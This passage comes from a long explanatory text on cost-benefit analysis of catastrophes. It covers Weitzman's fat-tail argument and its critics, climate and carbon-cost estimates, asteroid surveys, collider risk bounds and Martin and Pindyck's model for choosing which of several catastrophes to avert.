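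Another objection is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't model policies, so an infinite expected loss doesn't imply that any particular policy has an infinite benefit. For example, if no spacecraft could deflect the largest asteroids, the harm they would do wouldn't be a reason to build a spacecraft.

### Whether expected utility fails

Robert Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Once an analyst limits it, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. If the thin-tailed hazard in the table had a 2 in 100 chance of cutting consumption to a tenth, instead of 1 in 100, removing it would be worth 15 percent of consumption. Removing the fat-tailed hazard is worth 8 percent with the floor at a tenth, 13 percent with the floor at a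 hundredth, and more than 15 percent with the floor at a thousandth.

Antony Millner, who reviewed the debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), also thought the objection to the utility function was the strongest. In his view, a more general model could answer the complaints about fat tails and missing policies. But he argued that giving up the usual utility function leaves economists with the harder problem of how a society should value a catastrophe, especially one that changes how many people are alive.

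These replies show that expected utility theory still holds. One of its usual axioms, continuity, implies that people will accept a risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a small gain if the risk is low enough. Someone who prefers $2 to $1, for example, should accept some tiny risk of death for the extra dollar. CRRA utility with a γ of 1 or more violates this axiom because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Economists chose the function because it is easy to work with and describes ordinary changes in income reasonably well, but neither reason supports using it to evaluate the end of civilization.

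People may be willing to pay only a modest amount to avoid a catastrophe even when the price of one guaranteed unit of consumption is infinite. Suppose γ is 0.5 and there is a 1 percent chance of losing all consumption. The first guaranteed unit is infinitely valuable at the margin because someone might have nothing else. But utility is finite even at zero consumption, and removing the whole risk is worth only about 2 percent of consumption. Weitzman took the infinite price as a sign of how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe, but it is a poor guide when γ is below 1.

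### Weitzman's answer to his critics

Weitzman agreed that economists could easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but replied that the result would then be a large number that depended on how they did it. He developed this reply in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), where he argued from examples that unlikely but severe outcomes should matter a great deal in any economic analysis of climate change.

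One of Weitzman's examples was the damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost consumption. Most models multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming. He thought exp(−aT²) was more reasonable at high temperatures. The table sets a at 0.004, so that both formulas give a loss of about 2.5 percent at 2.5°C.

| Warming | Loss with the usual formula | Loss with Weitzman's formula |
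|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 5°C | 9% | 10% |
| 10°C | 29% | 33% |
| 20°C | 62% | 80% |

The choice between these two formulas matters little below 10°C. Both extrapolate from small amounts of warming, which is a more serious problem. A loss of about 30 percent at 10°C seems low when Weitzman expected warming of 10 to 20°C to cause mass extinctions and the breakdown of ecosystems. Both formulas also assume that extra goods can fairly easily make up for a hotter planet. When Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson dropped this assumption in Nordhaus's model, the optimal cuts in emissions were much deeper, even with no uncertainty.

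Weitzman compared the choice between specifications to buying fire insurance on conflicting advice. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether a homeowner needs it, she shouldn't toss a coin, because going without insurance could cost her far more than buying it needlessly. In the earlier example, someone who gives equal weight to the two hazards and sets the floor at a thousandth gets a price of 66, half the fat-tailed figure and 33 times the thin-tailed one. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to give the tail some weight, but it doesn't determine how much insurance to buy, and he admitted that he couldn't say how much more society should spend on cutting emissions.

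### Acting now or correcting course later

Nordhaus suggested that society could watch the climate and change course if warming turned out to be dangerous. This approach works well for pollutants that leave the air quickly. But Weitzman reported that about 70 percent of each ton of carbon dioxide emitted is still in the air after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after 1,000 years. By the time people know that the climate is highly sensitive, they may be unable to prevent the damage.

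Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the climate is sensitive enough to cause $200 trillion of damage. Cutting emissions now would cost $4 trillion and prevent the damage. A government that waits spends nothing unless it finds out that the climate is sensitive, in which case it starts an emergency programme for $8 trillion. If the programme is certain to work, the expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × $8 trillion = $400 billion, a tenth of the cost of acting now. If it has only a 50 percent chance of working, the expected cost is 0.05 × ($8 trillion + 0.5 × $200 trillion) = $5.4 trillion, and acting now is cheaper.

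Waiting is better in this example if the late programme has more than a 64 percent chance of working. If the possible damage were ten times larger, the programme would need a 96 percent chance. So a worse tail strengthens the case for early action only to the extent that a late programme might fail. The economist Gernot Wagner argues for acting early using the example of an asteroid that has a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth about a century from now. He thinks people would act soon, even if preventing the impact took only a decade and they might later learn that the chance was 4 percent. They would be right to do so if they doubted that a late attempt would succeed, but waiting a few decades would do little harm if they could rely on a late attempt.

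Early spending on low-carbon technology can also be irreversible, and Weitzman acknowledged that some of it could be wasted. But most power stations last for decades and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emitting too much is harder to undo than spending too much early. He also wanted research into cooling the planet artificially, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might work fast enough to be used in an emergency, but it could have severe side effects.

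Extra emissions also raise the risk of extreme warming faster than they raise median warming. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reproduces estimates that Wagner and Weitzman published in 2015. When greenhouse gases rise from 500 to 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, median warming increases from 2.2°C to 3.4°C and the chance of more than 6°C increases from 1.2 percent to 11 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumed tail of the probability distribution, but they show how a policy that changes median warming only moderately could still prevent much of the risk of extreme warming.

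### Catastrophes in the social cost of carbon

Governments can account for these risks in ordinary decisions through the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If that cost is $100, a rule that prevents a million tons of emissions has a climate benefit of $100 million. Economists calculate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to temperature and temperature to economic output.

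In 2010 a US government working group used three such models. DICE, which Nordhaus developed, used a survey of experts to account for catastrophes but ruled out a total loss of output. PAGE allowed separately for catastrophic damage, and according to Frank it was the only one of the three whose damage function included a range of possible losses at each temperature. The third model, FUND, tended to produce much lower estimates.

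Simon Dietz tested Weitzman's argument in 2011 by running PAGE with fat-tailed uncertainty. He assumed that climate change could destroy at most 99 percent of consumption, which is about the same floor as a λ of 100 implies when γ is 2. Frank reports these results, in 2008 dollars per ton:

| Emissions | Yearly discount for impatience | γ | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
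| Business as usual | 0.1% | 1 | $21 | $445 | $1,862 |
| Business as usual | 1.5% | 3 | $5 | $346 | $1,359 |
| Stabilized at 550 parts per million | 0.1% | 1 | $27 | $378 | $1,741 |
| Stabilized at 550 parts per million | 1.5% | 3 | $4 | $224 | $335 |

For emissions stabilized at 550 parts per million, the working group got a mean of about $43 from the same model at a discount rate of 2.5 percent. The group generally used higher discount rates than Dietz did, so the figures aren't strictly comparable and fat tails explain only part of the gap.

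In Dietz's results, the disputes over discounting and catastrophes both matter, although Weitzman had suggested that the one over discounting might matter less. With stabilized emissions, changing the discounting assumptions cuts the mean from $378 to $224 because the worst damage is a century or more away. In the last row, the mean is two-thirds of the 95th percentile, which suggests that a few extreme simulations account for much of the mean.

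Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to report catastrophic possibilities, because leaving them out also affects policy. He accepts that this requires putting a value on civilization, which nobody knows how to do. Estimates under several floors would at least let officials see how much the results depend on that choice.

Official practice in the United States has moved the other way. President Trump's Executive Order 14154 of January 2025 disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates, and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permitting and regulation. A regulator who omits it from a cost-benefit analysis in effect values the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at zero, which is below the 5th percentile in every row of Dietz's results.

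## Asteroids and particle colliders, where the odds are measured or only argued

Craters and sky surveys show how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth, but physicists can only argue about how likely a particle collider is to destroy it. Analysts have applied cost-benefit analysis to both risks, and the answer is clear for asteroids but depends on assumptions that are hard to check for colliders.

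### How often asteroids hit, and how many people they would kill

In 2002 NASA was trying to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometre by the end of 2008, and it asked a team of specialists whether to look for smaller ones too. In NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), the team estimated how many objects wider than D kilometres have orbits that pass close to the Earth's:

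N = 198 × D^(−2.354)

Objects twice as wide are about five times rarer. Each object has a chance of about 8.4 in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. The 198 wider than 1 kilometre therefore produce about one impact every 600,000 years, and the 20,000 wider than 140 metres produce about one every 6,000 years.

For small asteroids, the team multiplied the area the blast would destroy by average population density. Larger asteroids could disrupt the climate worldwide. The team assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 kilometres wide would kill 10 percent of humanity, and added 10 percentage points for each further step in size. The table leaves out tsunamis.

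| Diameter | Average time between impacts of about this size | Average deaths per impact | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 metres | 1,600 years | 11,000 | 7 |
| 200 metres | 25,000 years | 75,000 | 3 |
| 1 kilometre | 1.1 million years | 1.7 million | 1.5 |
| 2 kilometres | 5.6 million years | 1.2 billion | 210 |
| 5 kilometres | 50 million years | 3.6 billion | 73 |

Expected deaths rise sharply as asteroid size increases from 1 to 2 kilometres because of the assumed climate effects. The impact frequencies come from observation, but nobody has observed how many people an impact of this size would kill. When the team shifted the whole scale of climate deaths two size steps up or down, its estimate of 1,000 expected deaths a year from these effects changed to about 320 or 3,100.

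### What a search is worth

Including people in the path of tsunamis, asteroids of all sizes caused about 1,250 expected casualties a year. The team expected the existing search to reduce this to about 300 by 2008, by finding most of the largest objects. Finding an asteroid doesn't stop it, but nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, and decades of notice would give people time to deflect one that wasn't. The yearly benefit of a search is

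C × (h_P + h_I) + W × (1 − C) × h_P

Here C is the share of dangerous objects that are in the catalogue, and W is the chance of spotting an uncatalogued one days to months before it hits. The yearly expected losses are h_P for people and h_I for property. Only the first term includes property, because a late warning lets people leave but doesn't save their buildings.

NASA's team scaled an American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.96 million to average world income, which gave $1.6 million. It added $98,000 per casualty for property, equal to 20 years of world output per person. At these values, preventing 90 percent of the remaining 300 casualties a year is worth about $460 million annually. The team found several search systems that could remove 90 percent of the risk from objects under a kilometre, at a total cost of $236 million to $397 million. It recommended a survey that would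 find 90 percent of the dangerous objects wider than 140 metres within 7 to 20 years.

The $460 million figure is too high. More than half of the 300 casualties are people in the path of a tsunami, and the team thought that perhaps only a tenth of them would die. The team used their number as a stand-in for property damage but valued each person as a death. Counting only a tenth of them and leaving out the largest asteroids, which even a modest search would find, lowers the survey's benefit to about 60 lives a year, worth about $100 million.

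The team's spreadsheet also corrected for inflation but applied no further discount rate, so a life saved in 2100 counted as much as one saved in 2010. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $100 million a year forever has a present value of about $3.4 billion, and at 7 percent about $1.5 billion. Both are several times the cost of the survey. Deflection would cost extra, but the chance that an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits in a given century is about 1.7 percent, so a $10 billion mission would add an expected cost of $170 million before discounting.

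The return per dollar is a poor guide to which telescope to buy. The team estimates that a $32 million telescope in Hawaii would return 131 times its cost in ten years, and a $223 million telescope in orbit would return 21 times its cost. But the orbiting telescope would produce about $470 million more in benefits for about $190 million more.

Posner used a quicker test, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss it could cause, which gives the probability at which spending equals the expected loss. The world spent about $4 million a year on asteroids, and he put the loss from a 2-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. The ratio is 1 in 750 million. He estimated the yearly chance of such an impact at 1 in 250,000, which is far higher, so he concluded that the world should spend more. His estimate is about twelve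 times the one in NASA's study, but the conclusion holds with either.

Parson agrees with the conclusion but objects that the test ignores what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose spending E reduces the probability P of a loss L according to P = kE^(−a). Total cost, E + PL, is then lowest when

E = a × P × L

Posner's test is exact only when a is 1. If spending does little to reduce the risk, so that a is 0.1, the best amount to spend is a tenth of the expected loss. If nothing can stop the asteroid, the best amount is zero.

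### Later surveys and 2024 YR4

In 2005 Congress told NASA to report on how to survey near-Earth objects and divert one on a collision course. Congress also adopted the 140-metre goal, with a deadline of 2020, which NASA missed. By 2025 astronomers had found well over 90 percent of the objects wider than a kilometre, but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. Deflection became more credible in 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour.

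In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1 percent in late January 2025, peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, and had fallen to 0.004 percent six days later.

This rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a long range of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact. If the range is 1.3 million kilometres long and includes the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better data shorten the range to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Once the Earth is outside the range, the chance drops to almost zero. If the method is sound, about 3 in every 100 asteroids whose estimated chance reaches 3 percent will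 hit.

A 3.1 percent chance of impact, multiplied by the average of 11,000 deaths for an asteroid of this size, gives about 340 expected deaths. However, NASA's study found that about three-quarters of such impacts would kill nobody, while 12 percent would kill more than 10,000 people if nobody evacuated. Astronomers had almost eight years before the possible impact, so they could wait for better data before anyone paid for a deflection mission.

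### The fear of strange matter

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared that it could make a strangelet, a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

- strange matter can be stable
- some strangelets have a negative charge and last long enough to matter
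- the collider can make them
- they survive being slowed down by ordinary matter
- they then fuse with nuclei and grow in a runaway reaction.

The Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres across. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

They also had an argument from observation. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. Suppose each run of the collider has a probability p of disaster, and cosmic rays have already done the equivalent of n runs on the Moon. The chance that the Moon survived them all is

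(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were 3/n, this chance would be only 5 percent, so p is probably lower. With a million equivalent runs, for example, p is probably below 3 in a million.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that cosmic-ray and collider collisions are equivalent. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving fast, and a strangelet might break up before it slows down. In a collider, the nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge moving slowly and survive. The bound on the risk therefore depends on what physicists assume about strangelets. Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk for Brookhaven, derived three bounds from the Moon's survival. Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars. The table applies each bound to a population of 6 billion.

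| Basis for the bound | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, middle bound | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, if the Earth is destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

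In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argued that these bounds were far too weak for such a large loss. In their first draft, Busza and colleagues had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows for 600,000 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that time their own bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

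Kent calculated that the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a million billion a year to be consistent with official policy on radiation, even if future generations were given no value. That is about 6 expected deaths in a million years. The main bound from exploding stars is 2 million times higher than this limit.

Kent stressed that these are upper limits and that the real risk may be zero. After his criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks about the bounds and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this position might be defensible but pointed out that the public had heard a different one. His criticism of the bounds is sound, but no bound in the table comes close to meeting his standard, so a decision to run the collider had to rest mainly on theory.

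Physicists had set a limit of this kind before without explaining it. In 1959 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Kent wanted the public and independent experts to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also calls for a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the safety case.

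### Posner's calculation for the collider

Posner assumed that the collider would produce benefits of $250 million a year for ten years and that its costs had a present value of $1.7 billion. He put the chance of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10 million a year and the loss at $600 trillion, based on his reduced value of $50,000 per life. At his discount rate of 3 percent, $1 a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today, so the calculation is:

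- benefits: $250 million × 8.53 = $2.1 billion
- expected loss: $600 trillion × 1/10 million × 8.53 = $0.5 billion
- net value: $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion.

The risk turns a gain of $0.4 billion into a small loss. Parson objects that reasonable changes to the numbers reverse the answer. In the table, the yearly benefits stay at $250 million.

| Chance of disaster per year | Value per life | Present value of the risk | Net value of the collider |
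|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN bound) | $50,000 | $10 million | +$0.4 billion |
| 1 in 500 billion (lowest Brookhaven bound) | $50,000 | $10,000 | +$0.4 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $5 million | $51 billion | −$51 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Posner got his 1 in 10 million by interpolating between the two teams' figures, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million. It is close to their simple average. The geometric mean, a natural choice for numbers this far apart, is 1 in 50 million, and using it would make the net value positive. Both teams' figures are upper limits, so any average of them probably overstates the risk.

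The benefits are equally uncertain. Posner thought they might be close to zero, and if they were $200 million a year, the collider would only just cover its costs even with no risk. Parson's deeper objection is that the choice depends on how much a society values knowledge compared with caution, and that adding up what individuals would pay can't settle that choice. The only obvious way to reduce the risk is to give up that kind of research. He thinks the calculation helps frame the question but doesn't help answer it.

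### When the safety argument might be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

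P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in a million

The resulting risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would barely change a reported risk of 10 percent.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. They also divide flaws into three kinds: the theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. If the chances of these flaws are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 respectively, the argument has about a 1.2 percent chance of being flawed.

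The formula doesn't determine how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that number controls the result:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a proof that a new toaster can't destroy the Earth had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, nobody would think the toaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. A failed argument about a collider is more worrying because colliders are less familiar, but the formula can't show how much more. Adding a second, independent argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed reduces the chance that both fail to 1 in a million.

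Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40. A risk that small would be safe to ignore, but the chance that the argument for it is wrong must be far larger.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

If even a safe-looking experiment carries some chance of ending the world, expected value might seem to forbid almost everything. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a huge reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his word, he can promise a reward so large that paying him has the higher expected value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for taking unlikely disasters seriously when the stakes are high enough.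 It replies that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but that reply doesn't help with colliders.

Tiny probabilities dominate the analysis only if the loss is large enough. With 8 billion people and a value of a statistical life of $10 million, human extinction costs $80 quadrillion, so removing a 1 in a million billion risk of it is worth only $80. If the analyst also counts 10 million billion future lives at the same value, removing that risk is worth about $100 million. If the loss has no limit, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, no probability is small enough to ignore.

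One proposal is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because such men ignore that risk. This threshold is too high for public policy. The road barrier that cuts each driver's yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 would have no value, although it saves a life every year.

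A lower threshold has the same difficulty, because whether a risk falls below it depends on how people divide the risk up. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and laboratories plan 1,000 experiments, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of destroying the Earth. A regulator who judges them one at a time would approve them all and accept a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. Judging them together avoids this, but someone has to decide whether to add up the risk for one machine, one country or a century of physics.

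The regulator also needs to know whether a risk is above or below the threshold. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the threshold is 1 in 10 million. The report's figure of 1 in a billion is below that, so the risk would be of no concern. Allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed leaves a risk of 1 in a million, which is above the threshold.

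## Seven catastrophes competing for one budget

The calculations for pandemics, climate change and asteroids each evaluate one catastrophe as if society had no others to avert. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give the wrong answer. A society may be right not to avert a catastrophe even when the benefit of averting it, considered by itself, exceeds the cost.

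### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Suppose consumption is 1 today and would also be 1 at some future date, but two catastrophes are certain to happen before then. Each halves consumption, so future consumption will be a half if society averts one of them and a quarter if it averts neither. With relative risk aversion (γ) of 2 and no discounting, welfare is

W = −(1/consumption today + 1/future consumption)

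Values of W closer to zero are better. If society averts neither catastrophe, W = −(1 + 4) = −5. If it gives up a share w of its consumption at both dates to avert one, W = −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). This equals −5 when w is 40 percent, which is therefore society's willingness to pay (WTP) to avert one catastrophe. If it averts both, W = −2/(1 − w), so the WTP is 60 percent, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate WTPs.

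Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of whatever consumption is left after paying for the other.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting any one of the catastrophes is worth 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society does best by averting exactly one.

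Each catastrophe is what economists call a background risk to the other. It leaves people with less to lose, but it also makes each further loss hurt more, because an extra unit of consumption is worth more when people are poorer. When γ is above 1, the second effect is larger, so willingness to pay to avert the other catastrophe rises. Once society has averted the first, averting the second is worth only 33 percent of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

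An analyst who ignored the background risk would make the opposite mistake. She would estimate the WTP for each project at 33 percent and recommend averting neither catastrophe, which is the worst of the three options.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes arrive at random. Each type has a constant hazard rate, and each event permanently removes a random share of consumption. The same type can happen again. Society can eliminate a type by paying a permanent tax τ on consumption, and w is the largest tax it would accept for this. To choose between projects, they convert both numbers into utility:

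B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

It follows that adding one more catastrophe to a set is worthwhile only if

B/K > 1 + sum of the Bs already in the set

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the right-hand side would be 1. In the two-catastrophe example, B/K is 0.67/0.54, or 1.24, and the hurdle for the second project is 1.67. If γ is 1, the interdependence disappears and the ordinary test works.

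Starting with the best single project and working down the list can miss the best combination. Suppose γ is 2, and averting one catastrophe is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent. Averting each of two others is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33 against 1.28 for either of the others. But averting only the other two scores 1.41, while averting all three scores 1.37. A government therefore has to compare every combination, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

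Small projects raise the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces 200 independent hazards, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Every project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but paying for all 200 would leave people with 5 percent of their consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2014) used this kind of example in *Averting Catastrophes*, a working-paper version of the study, to argue that some interdependence among projects is inevitable. In their model, society should stop after 17 such projects if γ is 2 and after 6 if γ is 4.

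### The seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes, assuming that consumption grows by 2 percent a year and that people discount future utility at the same rate. Each WTP in the table allows for the other six catastrophes as background risks.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | WTP, γ = 2 | WTP, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
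| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% (avert) | 30.9% (avert) |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% (avert) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6% (avert) | 14.1% (avert) |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% (avert) | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% (avert) | 9.6% (avert) |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% (avert) | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Every WTP is higher than the cost, so the ordinary test would approve all seven projects whether γ is 2 or 4. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, a society with a γ of 2 should avert every catastrophe except earthquakes and climate change. With a γ of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

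The switch happens because a climate catastrophe is rare and large, while bioterrorism is more frequent and does less damage. Raising γ from 2 to 4 makes the expected utility loss from one climate catastrophe nine times larger, but the loss from one bioterrorist attack only about three times larger. For climate, B/K rises from 1.2, below the hurdle of 1.5, to 6.2, above the new hurdle of 4.0. For bioterrorism, it rises from 1.6, above the hurdle of 1.4, to 2.9, below the new hurdle of 4.8.

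A more risk-averse society therefore averts four catastrophes here instead of five. Martin and Pindyck prove that if γ is high enough and at least one project passes the ordinary test, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

The ordinary test does less harm in this example than the theory might suggest. At a γ of 2, averting the best five catastrophes is worth as much to people as a permanent 28 percent rise in consumption, and averting all seven is worth 27 percent. At a γ of 4, the figures are 51 and 48 percent. Averting too many catastrophes wastes 1 or 2 percent of consumption, far less than people would forgo if none were averted. The mistake becomes ruinous only when the list is long, as with the 200 small hazards.

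### How rough the numbers are

Martin and Pindyck call their inputs "speculative and largely illustrative". The best data are for natural disasters. A study they cite counted 2,597 floods, storms and earthquakes in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008, or about one per country every three years. Only the very largest had a statistically significant effect on GDP ten years later. The 1 percent average loss is Martin and Pindyck's own approximation. The disaster rates are also per country, while the pandemic and climate figures are for global events.

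For nuclear terrorism, they averaged two estimates. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that an attack on the United States within ten years was about as likely as not, which implies a yearly rate of 7 percent. Others put the ten-year chance at 5 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year. At that lower rate, and with γ at 2, averting nuclear terrorism would be worth about 1 percent of consumption. At a cost of 3 percent, it would fail even the ordinary test. No such attack has happened in the 22 years since Allison wrote, but there would be about a 1 in 5 chance of this even if his rate were right, so the record is only weak evidence against his estimate.

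The case for averting the mega-virus also depends on a guess, though it seems the safest choice in the table. Martin and Pindyck assumed a pandemic every 50 years that kills 3.5 percent of people on average, which implies 7 deaths per 10,000 people a year. Fan and colleagues' estimates for influenza imply about 1. If pandemics were a seventh as frequent as Martin and Pindyck assumed, averting them would be worth only 2.3 percent of consumption at a γ of 2, and the mega-virus would drop off the list of catastrophes to avert. Martin and Pindyck knew of no estimates of the cost of averting one and chose 2 percent as a best guess.

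Some of the conclusions are also sensitive to small changes in cost. At a γ of 4, storms are not worth averting at a cost of 2 percent, but they would be at 1.96 percent. If γ rises above about 4.3, the expected loss of utility in the model becomes infinite, for much the same reason as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. The WTPs at a γ of 4 are so high partly because 4 is close to that limit.

Martin and Pindyck left nuclear war, asteroids and other risks off their list, even though any risk that society doesn't avert raises the value of averting the rest. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), expresses doubt that anyone could account for every possible disaster and raises the question of whether a government would have to consider even the most outlandish ones before it could act.

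### Lost lives and lost consumption

The table treats deaths as if they were lost consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck convert them with the formula behind Weitzman's floor, but they divide the value of a statistical life (VSL) by lifetime consumption instead of one year's. With this ratio, s, set at 7 and γ at 2, a death does as much harm as cutting a living person's consumption to an eighth of its level, compared with a cut to about a hundredth in Weitzman's version. The formula therefore leaves a lot of room for judgment about how bad death is.

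On these assumptions, a pandemic that kills a random 5 percent of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by 26 percent. The deaths are worse than a 5 percent cut in everyone's consumption because each person who dies loses nearly everything, while the cut is small for each person.

Martin and Pindyck then asked what society would pay to avert pandemics in a world that also has severe economic slumps. In their lower-risk case, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills 4 percent of people, while a slump comes every 13 years and permanently cuts consumption by 12 percent. With γ at 3, averting pandemics is worth about 10 percent of consumption and averting slumps about 23 percent. Their formulas give about 29 percent for averting both. Without the threat of slumps, WTP to avert pandemics would be about a third lower.

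The 10 percent is probably too high, because it is based on an average pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, and the 1968 pandemic killed only about 100,000 Americans. Martin and Pindyck also point out that, at their VSL, all American lives together are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Cutting s to 2 or 3 still gives a WTP of 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. Even a much lower death toll would therefore justify spending more, provided that the extra money reduced the risk.

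The 2015 selection rule also fails when deaths are included, because a deadly catastrophe divides people into the dead and the survivors, whose losses differ. A government would instead have to calculate welfare separately for every combination of projects. The calculation assumes that survivors consume as much as before, but Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that this was not true during COVID-19.

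### Links between catastrophes, and events that happen once

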